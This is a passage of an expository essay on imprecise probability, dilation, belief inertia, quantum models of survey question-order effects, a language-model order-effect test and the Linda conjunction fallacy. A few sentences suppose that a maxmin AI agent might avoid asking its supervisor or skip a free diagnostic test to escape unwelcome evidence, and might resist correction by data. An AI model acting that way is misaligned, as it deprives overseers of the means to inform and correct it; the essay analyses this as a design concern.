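One can also deny Elga's premise that a rational agent may not decline both bets. Chandler points out that the agent never faces a single choice between both bets and neither, so the usual principle against choosing an option that is worse in every case does not apply. Levi accepted that a rational agent may decline both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that permit the agent to decline both without requiring it to. They add that Elga's reasoning would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable,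 which seems too strong. Some proposals for AI agents that do not resist shutdown depend on the agent finding some options incomparable. Still, even if declining both bets is permissible, the agent passes up $5, and a designer would want to know how often it will do so.

The agent in Elga's case forgoes money because of its decision rule, since the same credal set can earn $5 or nothing depending on the rule. If a tester offered the pair of bets 1,000 times, a maxmin agent that judged each bet separately would forgo $5,000, although the tester could not take any money from it this way. An agent that looked ahead or kept to a plan would earn the $5,000, but only if it received both offers and knew about both. If an AI system runs as many copies that do not share records, one copy might receive bet A and another bet B, and both would decline unless the designers had given them a joint policy.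 Copies that shared one precise credence would take at least one of the bets between them without communicating.

### When news reverses a plan

Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, causes a more serious problem. Suppose someone draws a ball and will tell the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins $100. If not, the agent has to bet on red or black, and wins $100 if that bet is correct.

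Before hearing anything, a maxmin agent plans to bet on black. Yellow wins either way, so this is Ellsberg's choice between black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow, and the agent prefers black-or-yellow because it has a known 2/3 chance of winning.

Now the agent hears that the ball is not yellow, and conditions each distribution in its credal set separately. If a distribution gave black a probability of b, its new probability for red is (1/3) / (1/3 + b). Since b can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3. Red has the higher minimum, so the agent switches to red. The agent's plan already covered this news, so the switch violates dynamic consistency.

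| | Lowest chance of winning, before the news | Lowest chance of winning, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 0 |
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The reversal also occurs with a narrower range. If b lies between 1/6 and 1/2, the agent still plans to back black (2/3 against 1/2) and still switches to red (2/5 against 1/3). The reversal happens because black and yellow hedge each other. An urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, which also win. Once the agent knows the ball is not yellow, that hedge is gone. An agent with a single distribution never reverses like this, because it prefers black both before and after the news if b is above 1/3, and red both times if b is below 1/3.

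A trader can make money from the reversal if the agent judges each trade separately. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow. The trader offers to exchange it for a black-or-yellow ticket and charges $30. The exchange raises the lowest expected value from $33.3 to $66.7, so the agent accepts. If the ball turns out to be yellow, the new ticket pays the same $100 as the old one, and the agent has lost $30. If it is not yellow, the trader offers to exchange the ticket for one that pays on red instead of black, for another $30. The agent accepts again, because its lowest expected value rises from $0 to $33.3. It now has the equivalent of its original ticket and has paid $60. Either way, it would have been better off refusing to trade, and the trader can do the same again with another urn.

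An agent that looks ahead avoids this by refusing the first exchange, because it foresees that it would pay for the second. But it still can't rely on itself to bet on black after hearing "not yellow", and it would pay up to $33.3 for a device that forced it to.

The reversal comes from combining the maxmin rule with updating each distribution separately. E-admissibility does not force the agent to switch, because every distribution that favours black before the news still favours it afterwards. But E-admissibility applied to one trade at a time allows the agent to make both losing exchanges. A maxmin agent can avoid the reversal by choosing a complete plan at the start and never reconsidering it, though this may take a lot of computation if many things could happen. It can also use a different update rule, as infra-Bayesianism does.

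### Dilation and paying not to know

New evidence can also make a precise credence imprecise. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone who knows whether a claim X is true writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin then lands with "X" facing up, and an onlooker who knows nothing about X has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

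Before the toss, the onlooker's credence in heads was 1/2. Suppose one member of the onlooker's credal set assigns X probability p. The coin shows "X" if X is true and it lands heads, or if X is false and it lands tails, so the probability that it shows "X" is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. The probability that it lands heads and shows "X" is ½p, so the probability of heads given that it shows "X" is ½p / ½ = p. Similarly, the probability of heads given that it shows "not X" is 1 − p. Since p can be anything from 0 to 1, the onlooker's credence in heads spreads from 1/2 to that whole range, whichever side is up.

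This is an example of dilation, which Pedersen and Wheeler define in *Demystifying Dilation* as the range of probabilities for an event getting wider at both ends after every possible result of an observation. White thinks dilation shows that something is wrong with imprecise credences. Seeing which side is up does not seem to give the onlooker any evidence about whether the coin landed heads. Dilation also seems to conflict with the Reflection Principle, which says roughly that an agent's credence now should match the credence it expects to have later. If the onlooker already knows that its credence in heads will soon range from 0 to 1, it should apparently have that credence now.

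The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a reply to the second point that draws on James Joyce, who compares a credal set to a committee. Each committee member satisfies Reflection, because its two possible future credences, p and 1 − p, average 1/2. The onlooker's two possible future states of belief also differ, even though the range for heads is the same in both, because a member that is confident of heads after seeing "X" is confident of tails after seeing "not X". The range therefore leaves out part of what the onlooker believes. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account, combined with Reflection, can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so its defenders must either give a good reason to reject Reflection or accept a precise credence in White's case.

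Pedersen and Wheeler respond to the intuition that the observation is irrelevant with an example of two tosses of a fair coin, where the result of the second may depend on the first in some unknown way. Each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but the probability that both do could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Given heads on the second toss, the probability of heads on the first is twice the probability that both land heads, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The second toss is clearly relevant here, because it might completely reveal the result of the first. Pedersen and Wheeler argue that examples like White's seem paradoxical because people treat two events as independent when the evidence leaves open a connection between them. If the events are independent under every member of the credal set, conditioning on one doesn't change the probability of the other, so there is no dilation.

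That seems right about White's coin. Heads and a visible "X" are independent only if X has probability 1/2, and the onlooker has no grounds for assuming that it does. Nielsen and Stewart show in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* that some of Pedersen and Wheeler's more general theorems about when dilation occurs are false, but the point about independence follows directly from the definition of conditional probability.

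Even if dilation is a reasonable change of belief, it can lead to strange choices. Suppose X is the claim about toothpaste, with a credence from 0.1 to 0.8, and a maxmin agent can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. If the agent decides without looking at the coin, the ticket has an expected profit of ½ × $100 − $40 = $10. If it looks and sees "X", the probability of heads could be as low as 0.1, for an expected loss of $30. If it sees "not X", the probability could be as low as 0.2, for an expected loss of $20, so it will decline the ticket in both cases. An agent that foresees this expects to make $10 if it doesn't look and nothing if it does, so it will pay up to $10 to keep the coin covered.

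The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, an agent with precise credences never expects to lose by receiving free information before it decides, since it can always ignore what it learns. This result fails for maxmin, which Elga cites as a weakness of the rule even though it escapes the two-bets argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele think part of Good's result can still hold for imprecise credences.

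Changing the decision rule does not remove dilation, because dilation comes from conditioning the credal set. Wheeler notes in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities* that the theory of lower previsions, which starts from an agent's buying prices for bets, avoids several other puzzles about updating but still has dilation. The $10 cost of looking, however, depends on how the agent chooses. If the agent resolved in advance to buy the ticket whatever the coin showed, and then did so, looking would cost it nothing.

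Anyone who can reveal information to a maxmin agent can therefore charge it to withhold that information, repeatedly if there are enough coins. For an AI agent under human supervision, the incentive to avoid evidence may matter more than the lost money. If the agent does not know how a supervisor's answer will bear on its task, it may prefer not to ask. It might also avoid a diagnostic test for the same reason, even if the test is free and its designers would want it to know the result.

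### Beliefs too wide to learn from

A very wide credal set can also make learning impossible, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose the evidence is 99 times more likely under the first of two rival hypotheses than under the second. Conditioning multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 99. An agent whose credence in it ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 will now have a credence from about 0.92 to 0.997. But if its credence ranged from 0 to 1, it will still range from 0 to 1. A member of the set that started at 0.01 moves to 0.5, but one that started much lower replaces it at 0.01, and the endpoints don't move.

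Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. This is strong evidence that the coin is nearly fair. But if an agent began with every possible opinion about the bias, its credence that the next flip will be heads still spans the whole range between 0 and 1. This is because some members of its set of probability functions barely respond to the evidence. For example, one might start with a credence of 0.9 in heads, weighted as if 900,000 heads and 100,000 tails had already been observed. After the 1,000 flips, its credence is 900,500 / 1,001,000, or about 0.8996. However many flips the agent sees, the set includes other members that barely change.

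Vallinder proves that excluding extreme starting credences is not enough. Suppose every member starts with a credence in heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and none rules out any range of biases in advance. For every number between 0.1 and 0.9, and every sequence of flips, some member will end up with that credence. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio between the two parameters of each prior, which act like the imaginary heads and tails above. But this again limits only the starting credence, so members with enormous numbers of both would remain. Limiting the total number of imaginary flips does work. If that total is two for every member, divided between heads and tails in any proportion, the agent's credence can begin anywhere between 0 and 1 and will end up between about 0.499 and 0.501.

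Joyce accepts that the agent in the coin example learns nothing, reasoning that an agent completely ignorant about the coin also has no settled opinion about what the flips would show. That is plausible for one strange coin, but Vallinder argues that the problem would affect almost everything. Joyce wants a credal set to include every credence function that the evidence allows. Before an agent has any evidence, this allows almost any credence in almost any claim about the world, so the agent could hardly begin to learn. A limit on stubbornness would help, but the evidence does not determine the limit. An imprecise Bayesian who has to choose one has a weaker objection to a classical Bayesian's choice of a single prior.

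Changing the update rule could also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions proposals to discard members that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. The stubborn member that started at 0.9 gave the observed flips a probability more than 10²⁰⁰ times lower than they would have with a fair coin, so any reasonable threshold would remove it. There is no standard threshold, and an agent that used any threshold would have to track both each member's current probabilities and how well that member had predicted the evidence.

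No decision rule can repair belief inertia on its own, because the evidence does not change the credal set. A maxmin agent in this state would pay nothing for a $1 ticket on heads or for one on tails, even after a million flips. It would not be easy to cheat, but its supervisors could not use data to correct it. A designer who wanted an AI agent to start with imprecise credences would therefore have to decide in advance how much evidence should change its mind.

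## The Clinton and Gore poll: question order and quantum probability

In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether they thought the same of Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. Clinton got a yes from 50% when the question about him came first and 57% when it came second. Gore got 68% when his question came first and 60% when it came second. Gore therefore led by 18 points in answers to the first question, but by only 3 points in answers to the second.

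Survey researchers have known about order effects like this for decades. A less obvious pattern in the same poll concerns how often people gave the two men different answers. Among those who said yes or no to both questions, the share was 22.1% when Clinton came first and 22.5% when Gore came first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, call this the QQ equality, for "quantum question":

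P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)

Classical probability does not require the two sides to be equal, but Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from quantum probability without adjustable parameters. They borrowed only the mathematics of quantum theory. Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues write in *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme* that researchers in this field assume "a fully classical brain".

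### Answers as projections

In quantum probability, a "yes" is a subspace, such as a line or a plane. The simplest version fits on a flat page and has four rules:

- A respondent's state of mind is an arrow of length 1.
- A yes-or-no question is a pair of perpendicular axes, one for each answer.
- The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis, which equals the squared cosine of the angle between them.
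- After the respondent answers, the arrow lies along the axis of that answer. Physicists call this collapse.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the probabilities of yes and no always add up to 1.

Suppose question A has its yes-axis at 0 degrees and its no-axis at 90, while question B has its yes-axis at 30 degrees and its no-axis at 120. The arrow starts at 60 degrees, which is 60 degrees from A's yes-axis and 30 degrees from B's. The chance of a yes to the first question is therefore cos² 60° = 25% if that question is A and cos² 30° = 75% if it is B.

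When B comes after A, a quarter of respondents have already said yes to A, so their arrows are at 0 degrees and 75% of them say yes to B. The other three quarters have said no to A, so their arrows are at 90 degrees, which is 60 degrees from B's yes-axis, and 25% of them say yes to B. In total, ¼ × ¾ + ¾ × ¼ = 37.5% say yes to B, half the share who do when B comes first. The same calculation for A after B gives ¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼ = 62.5%.

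| | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to A | 25% | 62.5% |
| Yes to B | 37.5% | 75% |
| Different answers to A and B | 25% | 25% |

Question order has a large effect on both yes rates but no effect on how often respondents answer the two questions differently. Whichever answer a respondent gives first, the arrow ends up 30 degrees from the matching answer to the other question, so the chance of giving the opposite answer is always 25%.

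With more dimensions, the chance of switching can depend on the first answer, but the equality still holds. Let P be the projection onto "yes to A", Q the projection onto "yes to B", and I the operation that changes nothing. If A comes first, the chance of two matching answers is the expected value of PQP + (I − P)(I − Q)(I − P) in the respondent's initial state. Projecting twice onto the same subspace has the same effect as projecting once, so the sum multiplies out to I − P − Q + PQ + QP. Swapping P and Q leaves this expression unchanged, so the chance of matching answers is the same in either order.

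If two questions share the same axes, their order makes no difference and the results are classical. Only questions whose axes are at an angle to each other, called incompatible questions, can produce order effects. On the flat page, someone who is certain about one of them has to be uncertain about the other.

The flat page is too simple for the real poll. In that model, someone who has just said yes to Clinton is as likely to say yes to Gore as someone who has just said yes to Gore is to say yes to Clinton, because the angle between two lines is the same from either side. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derived tests of the simplest quantum models from this symmetry. The Clinton and Gore figures clearly violate it. Of those who said yes to Clinton first, 92% went on to say yes to Gore, while only 74% of those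 who said yes to Gore first went on to say yes to Clinton. A quantum model of this poll therefore needs more dimensions, and so more adjustable numbers.

### How well the equality holds

One poll of this size is weak evidence for the equality. The difference between its two disagreement rates has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so a gap as small as the observed 0.3 points is partly luck. Stronger evidence comes from *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, in which Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 72 datasets, mostly national surveys with 651 to 3,006 participants each, and found that it held closely.

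The equality also holds for order effects that look quite different. In a 1995 poll about the Republican politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, Gingrich's rating fell from 48% when people were asked about him first to 41% when they were asked about him second, while Dole's rose from 69% to 71%. The comparison pushed the two men's ratings apart, whereas it had pulled Clinton's and Gore's together. Still, the share of people who gave different answers about the two men was nearly the same in both orders, at 40.3% and 40.6%.

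One of the polls that Wang and Busemeyer examined badly violates the equality. In 1999 Gallup asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, and the disagreement rates in the two question orders were 34% and 19%. The interviewers described each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him, so respondents learned something new between the two questions. But the quantum derivation assumes that only the first answer changes the respondent's state. This explanation is reasonable, though Wang and Busemeyer offered it years after the poll's results became public. According to Inside Science, the equality also failed, as the team expected, in a survey with a third question between the two.

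### Classical respondents whose answers change them

Wang and Busemeyer argued that classical models cannot account for these results. If respondents report opinions they already have, the order of the questions cannot matter. A model with a separate probability distribution for each order allows order effects, but it need not satisfy the equality. They also considered Markov models, in which an answer can change the respondent's state, and found that these do not generally satisfy the equality either. However, some Markov models do satisfy it.

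Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, prove that results from sequences of questions can never rule out a classical model in which answering changes the state, under the mild condition that the chance of an answer does not depend on which questions come later. Three states are enough for the Clinton and Gore poll: not yet asked, just said yes, and just said no. A respondent says yes to Clinton with probability 0.53 if asked about him first, 0.74 after saying yes to Gore, and 0.11 after saying no to Gore. Three more probabilities describe answers to the Gore question in the same way.

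This model reproduces the poll exactly, which shows that quantum probability isn't needed to fit the data. But it uses six adjustable numbers to match six independent facts, so it would fit a poll that violated the equality just as well. It therefore doesn't explain why the share of people who answer the two questions differently is the same in both orders.

Tull and Ozawa also describe a classical model that does explain this, which Masanao Ozawa and Andrei Khrennikov first wrote in quantum notation. Each respondent has an opinion of both men and belongs to one of three types. Steady respondents report their opinions. Matchers adopt their first answer as their opinion of the other man, and contrasters adopt the opposite. Steady respondents answer the two questions differently whenever their opinions differ, matchers never do, and contrasters always do. This holds whichever question comes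 first, so any mixture of the three types satisfies the equality exactly. With suitable proportions, the model fits the Clinton and Gore poll with an error of 0.75%.

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves the same for an even simpler process. With probability r, a respondent repeats the first answer. Otherwise the respondent answers the second question as if it had come first. If a and b are the yes rates for the two questions when each comes first, then:

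- B's yes rate in second place is b + r(a − b), so it moves towards A's.
- The chance of different answers is (1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b], which is the same in both orders.

With the percentages Gallup reported, a repetition rate of 0.44 predicts 60% for Gore in second place, which matches the poll, and 58% for Clinton, who got 57%. But it also predicts a disagreement rate of 0.28, well above the observed 0.22. This comparison is not quite fair, because Gallup's percentages include people who gave no clear answer. Without them, Clinton rises from 53% in first place to 59% in second, and Gore falls from 76% to 67%. A repetition rate of 0.42 then gives the right figure for Gore but predicts 63% for Clinton instead of 59%, and the predicted disagreement rate is still 0.28.

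The formula predicts too much disagreement because it treats a respondent's opinions of the two men as unrelated, when someone who trusts a president is probably more inclined to trust the vice president. This is easy to correct. Kang proves that if several groups each satisfy the equality, so does any mixture of them, provided the mixture is the same for both orders. Suppose that 48% of people initially trust both men, 5% only Clinton, 28% only Gore and 19% neither, and that everyone has a one-in-three chance of simply repeating their first answer. The results are then close to the poll:

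| Answers | Clinton first: poll | Clinton first: model | Gore first: poll | Gore first: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 49.7% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Yes to Clinton only | 4.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Yes to Gore only | 17.7% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 18.7% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 28.3% | 21.3% | 20.7% |

The remaining differences are within sampling error. This model has four adjustable numbers and satisfies the equality exactly, so the most famous example of a quantum order effect gives no reason to prefer quantum probability.

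Other surveys do provide evidence against repetition. If people repeat themselves at a fixed rate, the shift in the second answer should be proportional to the difference between the two ratings when each question is asked first. Kang notes that Wang and colleagues checked this in their human data and found a correlation of only 0.04. Repetition also cannot push two ratings apart, as happened with Gingrich and Dole, or raise both, as happened in a 1996 poll that asked how many white people dislike black people and how many black people dislike white people. A population with enough contrasters could produce either pattern and still satisfy the equality, but a model of that population would have up to 11 adjustable numbers, more than the results of a single poll can determine.

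### What quantum models have in their favour

The best remaining argument for quantum models is that they explain a lot with few assumptions. Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from general principles and then tested it, whereas someone who builds a classical model now can choose its rules to produce a known result. Tull and Ozawa accept that the classical models in their theorem do little more than store the data. They say that a quantum model that explained a large dataset with very few parameters would be compelling, even if classical alternatives existed. Pothos and Busemeyer (2022), in *Quantum Cognition*, add that the same principles account for other puzzles, such as people judging a combination of two claims more likely than one of them alone.

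Quantum models can also fail to fit data, so experiments can test them. In one experiment, people looked at pictures of faces and decided whether to attack or withdraw. When this was their only decision, 69% chose to attack, but only 59% did after first classifying the face as a "good guy" or a "bad guy". A two-dimensional quantum model can match these results if one angle is adjusted, but no angle lets it match another set of results, for wide faces.

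Repeated questions are a more serious problem. Someone who has said yes to the Clinton question will presumably say yes again a minute later, even after a question about Gore. But in the worked example, a respondent who says yes to A, answers B and then hears A again has only a 62.5% chance of repeating the yes. In *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014), Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, including Busemeyer, showed that standard quantum models cannot combine order effects with reliably repeated answers. The classical model with matchers and contrasters doesn't have this problem. For example, a matcher who says yes to Clinton then says yes to Gore and yes to Clinton again.

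More general quantum models, in which the new state depends less strictly on the answer, can also produce both effects. But anyone who allows these should also allow general classical models, and by the theorem of Tull and Ozawa, a classical model then exists. The economy argument is therefore strongest for simple quantum models, which do not easily account for repeated answers.

Some researchers still give the equality more weight than this. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* calls it "a falsifiable signature of quantum-like structure". The equality is falsifiable, but "signature" is too strong because several classical processes also satisfy it, as does any population with no order effects.

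### Bell tests

Tull and Ozawa think that only a different kind of experiment could exclude classical models. It would use joint decisions, in which a person judges two things at once, and apply a theorem that the physicist John Bell published in 1964.

Suppose each participant watches a video and answers one question about the sound and one about the picture. The sound question is either A ("Is it loud?") or A′ ("Is it far away?"), and the picture question is either B ("Is it red?") or B′ ("Is it natural?"). In a classical model, each participant can be thought of as having a definite answer ready for all four questions. If the answer to A matches the answer to B, B matches A′, and A′ matches B′, then A must match B′ as well. It follows that, across all participants:

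P(A matches B) + P(A′ matches B) + P(A′ matches B′) − P(A matches B′) ≤ 2

Quantum theory allows this sum to reach 1 + √2, or about 2.41, if the states of the two parts are entangled, meaning that describing each part separately doesn't capture how they are connected. A value above 2 would rule out every classical model in which the sound and the picture each have their own part of the mental state.

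The argument requires no-signalling, which means that the answer about the sound must not depend on which question the person hears about the picture. Particles in distant laboratories easily satisfy this condition, but two thoughts in one mind probably influence each other. Researchers have often reported Bell violations in how people combine concepts. According to Tull and Ozawa, none of those datasets satisfies no-signalling, so no model with two separate parts, classical or quantum, fits them. Even if an experiment succeeded, a classical model in which the first judgement affects the second could still explain the result, unless we assume that the mind handles the two judgements separately.

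Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala developed a theory of a related idea, contextuality, that allows for direct influence between questions. Results are contextual if answers to the same question differ between contexts by more than such influence could explain. For two questions asked in two orders, Kang shows that this happens only if the difference between the two disagreement rates is larger than the sum of the shifts in the two yes rates. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the difference is 0.3 points and the shifts add up to 14.8, so the results are far from contextual. No poll that satisfies the QQ equality exactly can be contextual in this sense, because the difference is then zero. Even the baseball poll is not contextual, because its difference is 15 points and its shifts add up to 25.

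### Whether an agent should believe this way

An order effect need not be a mistake if answering a question partly creates the opinion that a person reports. Someone who has never thought about Gore's honesty may reasonably use Clinton as a point of comparison. Order effects are harder to defend when the question is about a fact. Pothos and Busemeyer mention a study in which medical professionals judged how likely a disease was from two pieces of evidence, and their answers depended on which piece came first. The order had no bearing on the patient's condition, so a diagnostic system should not copy this effect.

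An agent whose credences about facts followed the quantum rules would also lose money. Suppose A and B in the earlier example are claims about the world. The agent's credence in B is 0.75, so it pays 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if B is true. The bookie then asks it to decide whether A is true. With probability 1/4 the agent decides that A is true, and its credence in B stays at 0.75. With probability 3/4 it decides that A is false, its credence in B falls to 0.25, and it sells the ticket back for 25 cents, losing 50 cents without receiving any evidence. Neither decision gives it a gain. The bookie can make a certain profit of 37.5 cents by adding a side bet on which way the agent will decide, at odds the agent considers fair.

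Engineers can make a system's state change whenever something reads it, without using quantum probability. Tresp, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bayes or Heisenberg*, do this in the Tensor Brain, a proposed model of perception and memory. They replace the quantum state with ordinary probabilities but keep the rule that reading out a label, such as the name of an object, changes the state. In a special case, the updates match Bayesian ones exactly. They argue that, in general, the updates remain practical to compute where exact Bayesian inference does not. The design is appealing because it saves computation, which has little to do with whether people's answers to pollsters follow quantum probability.

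### Language models

Language models are also sensitive to the order of questions and answer options, which matters to researchers who use them in place of survey respondents. Kang tested the equality on the small model Qwen3-4B, using the probabilities the model assigned to each answer where a poll would use percentages of people. Kang asked the first question and recorded the probability of each answer, then entered each answer into the conversation in turn and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying the probability of the first answer by the probability of the second answer given the first gave the chance of each pair. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions reversed.

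The 18 pairs of questions consisted of ten from real surveys, three variants of those with the names swapped, and five new ones. Kang counted a pair as nearly deterministic if the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements, and 17 of the 18 pairs met this criterion. For the eight pairs with a known date, Kang then told the model to answer as a survey respondent in that year, and seven were still nearly deterministic. People's answers to such questions vary much more, so the model's probabilities are a poor substitute for a survey.

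The model violated the equality on 13 of the 18 pairs, but this is weak evidence of how it forms its answers. It answered the survey questions with the letter A or B, and swapping what the letters stood for could change the result completely. For one pair, the disagreement rate was 56 percentage points lower in the first order than in the second with one assignment of letters, and 92 points higher with the other. Satisfying the equality was not informative either. On another pair, the model said yes to both questions with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61 in one order, and always said no to both in the other. The equality held because the model's two answers never differed in either order, even though question order had a large effect on them.

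Kang suggests testing a varied set of personas or models, which would be more like a population. The results would need to be reported for each one as well as together, since violations in opposite directions can cancel out. For someone supervising a single model, the order effects are more useful than the equality. Asking the same questions in both orders, in separate conversations, shows which answers depend on what came before.

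None of the pairs met the criterion for contextuality, although Kang's results were inconclusive for two pairs with direct questions and three with the persona. Other studies that Kang cites have conflicting results. Kumar and colleagues reported contextuality when language models work out what a pronoun refers to, and Lo and colleagues reported it on a large scale in BERT, an older language model. Tuan found none in a test of AI agents for business use. Aerts and colleagues reported Bell-type violations when language models combine concepts, but the interpretation of those results is disputed. The studies used different tasks and calculated probabilities differently, which may explain much of the disagreement.

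Even an undisputed case would not show that a language model needs quantum probability. A language model on an ordinary computer is a classical program that calculates the probability of each answer from the prompt. If its answers to different prompts do not fit a single joint distribution, a classical program still produced them.

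## The Linda problem: judgement errors in people and language models

Psychologists who favour quantum probability also use it to explain mistakes in judging probability. The most famous concerns a fictional woman called Linda. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described her as a bright, outspoken, single woman of 31 who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second option.

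This breaks a simple theorem. Every bank teller either is or is not a feminist, so

P(bank teller) = P(bank teller and feminist) + P(bank teller and not feminist)

The last term can't be negative, so the conjunction is never more probable than "bank teller" alone. Psychologists call the opposite judgement the conjunction fallacy. Imprecise credences would not justify it, because every distribution in a credal set satisfies this rule, and so the lower and upper probabilities do too.

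Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of making the error go away:

| Task | People | Favoured the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose a statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
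| Rate each statement | 64 graduate students with statistics training | 36% |

Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, but the "whether or not" wording should have prevented that. Physicians made the same error when judging symptoms. They ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a likely one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone 91% of the time. Of the 62 who answered a follow-up question, 60 had understood the problem as intended.

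In another test, participants could win $25 if a sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer one.

The error rate depends a lot on how the question is asked. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reports that later experiments found rates of 10% to 50% when people placed bets, and 20% to 40% when they estimated how many women in a group were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers.

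### When not knowing changes a choice

Researchers also try to explain the disjunction effect with quantum probability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992 that 3% of players cooperated when they knew the opponent had defected, and 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated. When they didn't know, 37% cooperated. If players who didn't know behaved like a mixture of the other two groups, the figure would be between 3% and 16%.

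Players who defect when they know the opponent's move, whichever it is, but cooperate when they don't know it violate the sure-thing principle. It is less clear that they violate the law of total probability, because telling players the opponent's move changes the conditions of the experiment. For example, a player might cooperate because they think similar people choose alike, so their own cooperation is a sign that the opponent will cooperate too. They lose that reason once they know the opponent's move.

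Pothos and Busemeyer cite four later studies of the game with similar results, and others that used a two-stage gamble or asked people to classify something before acting on it. The evidence from the gambling version is weaker. Anton Kühberger and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in 2001, and a 2020 study by Broekaert and colleagues found that the order of the conditions affects it.

### Three explanations

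In the quantum account, someone judging the conjunction first considers whether Linda is a feminist and then, having accepted that she is, whether she is a bank teller. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the yes-axis for "bank teller" is at 0 degrees, the yes-axis for "feminist" is at 45 degrees, and the person's initial state is at 75 degrees. The probability of "bank teller" alone is cos² 75°, or about 7%. The probability of "feminist" is cos² 30° = 75%. Accepting "feminist" moves the person's state to 45 degrees, where the probability of "bank teller" is cos² 45° = 50%, so the conjunction gets 75% × 50% = 37.5%.

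The route through "not feminist" adds ¼ × ½ = 12.5%. In classical probability, the two routes should add up to the direct probability of 7%, but they add up to 50%. Quantum theorists call the difference, −43 points, interference. Interference with the opposite sign could explain the disjunction effect by making cooperation more likely when the opponent's move is unknown.

Costello and Watts think that people reason classically but with a faulty memory. To judge how likely an event is, a person counts remembered cases of it and misreads each case with probability d. If the true proportion is p, the average estimate is

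p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = d + (1 − 2d)p

This makes rare events seem more common than they are, and common events seem rarer. The person recounts for each question, so a conjunction sometimes gets a higher estimate than one of its parts. Suppose someone remembers 100 women like Linda, of whom five are bank tellers and four are feminist bank tellers, and misreads a quarter of the cases. The average estimates are 27.5% for "bank teller" and 27% for the conjunction. Each estimate typically varies by about four points, so the conjunction gets the higher estimate more than 40% of the time.

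*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) explains the same bias as a sensible correction for small samples. In its model, a person remembers or imagines N cases, finds that the event happens in k of them, and estimates its probability as (k + β) / (N + 2β), where β reflects how unlikely extreme probabilities seem in advance. The paper's example is throwing a ball at a coconut at a village fair. Someone who remembers only one throw, which hit the coconut and knocked it off its stick, would not want to conclude that this always happens. If β is 1, the estimates are 2/3 for hitting the coconut, 2/3 for hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 for hitting it without knocking it off. These are less extreme than the remembered frequencies of 1, 1 and 0, and probably more accurate, but they are incoherent, because the last two add up to 1 when they should add up to 2/3.

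On average, this model makes the same predictions for simple events and conjunctions as the noise model with d = β / (N + 2β). For example, taking eight samples with β = 1 has the same average effect as misreading 10% of cases. The models differ on conditional probabilities, such as how likely the coconut is to fall if the ball hits it. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that their model predicted people's average answers better.

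### Testing them

Classical probability requires P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). In the noise model, both sides contain the same bias, so people's answers should satisfy this equation on average even though each answer is wrong. Costello and Watts found in two experiments that people's answers came very close to satisfying it. Pothos and Busemeyer accept that people's judgements satisfy identities of this kind, that the quantum model does not, and that nobody has yet solved this problem. This is strong evidence against the quantum model as a general account of how people estimate probabilities.

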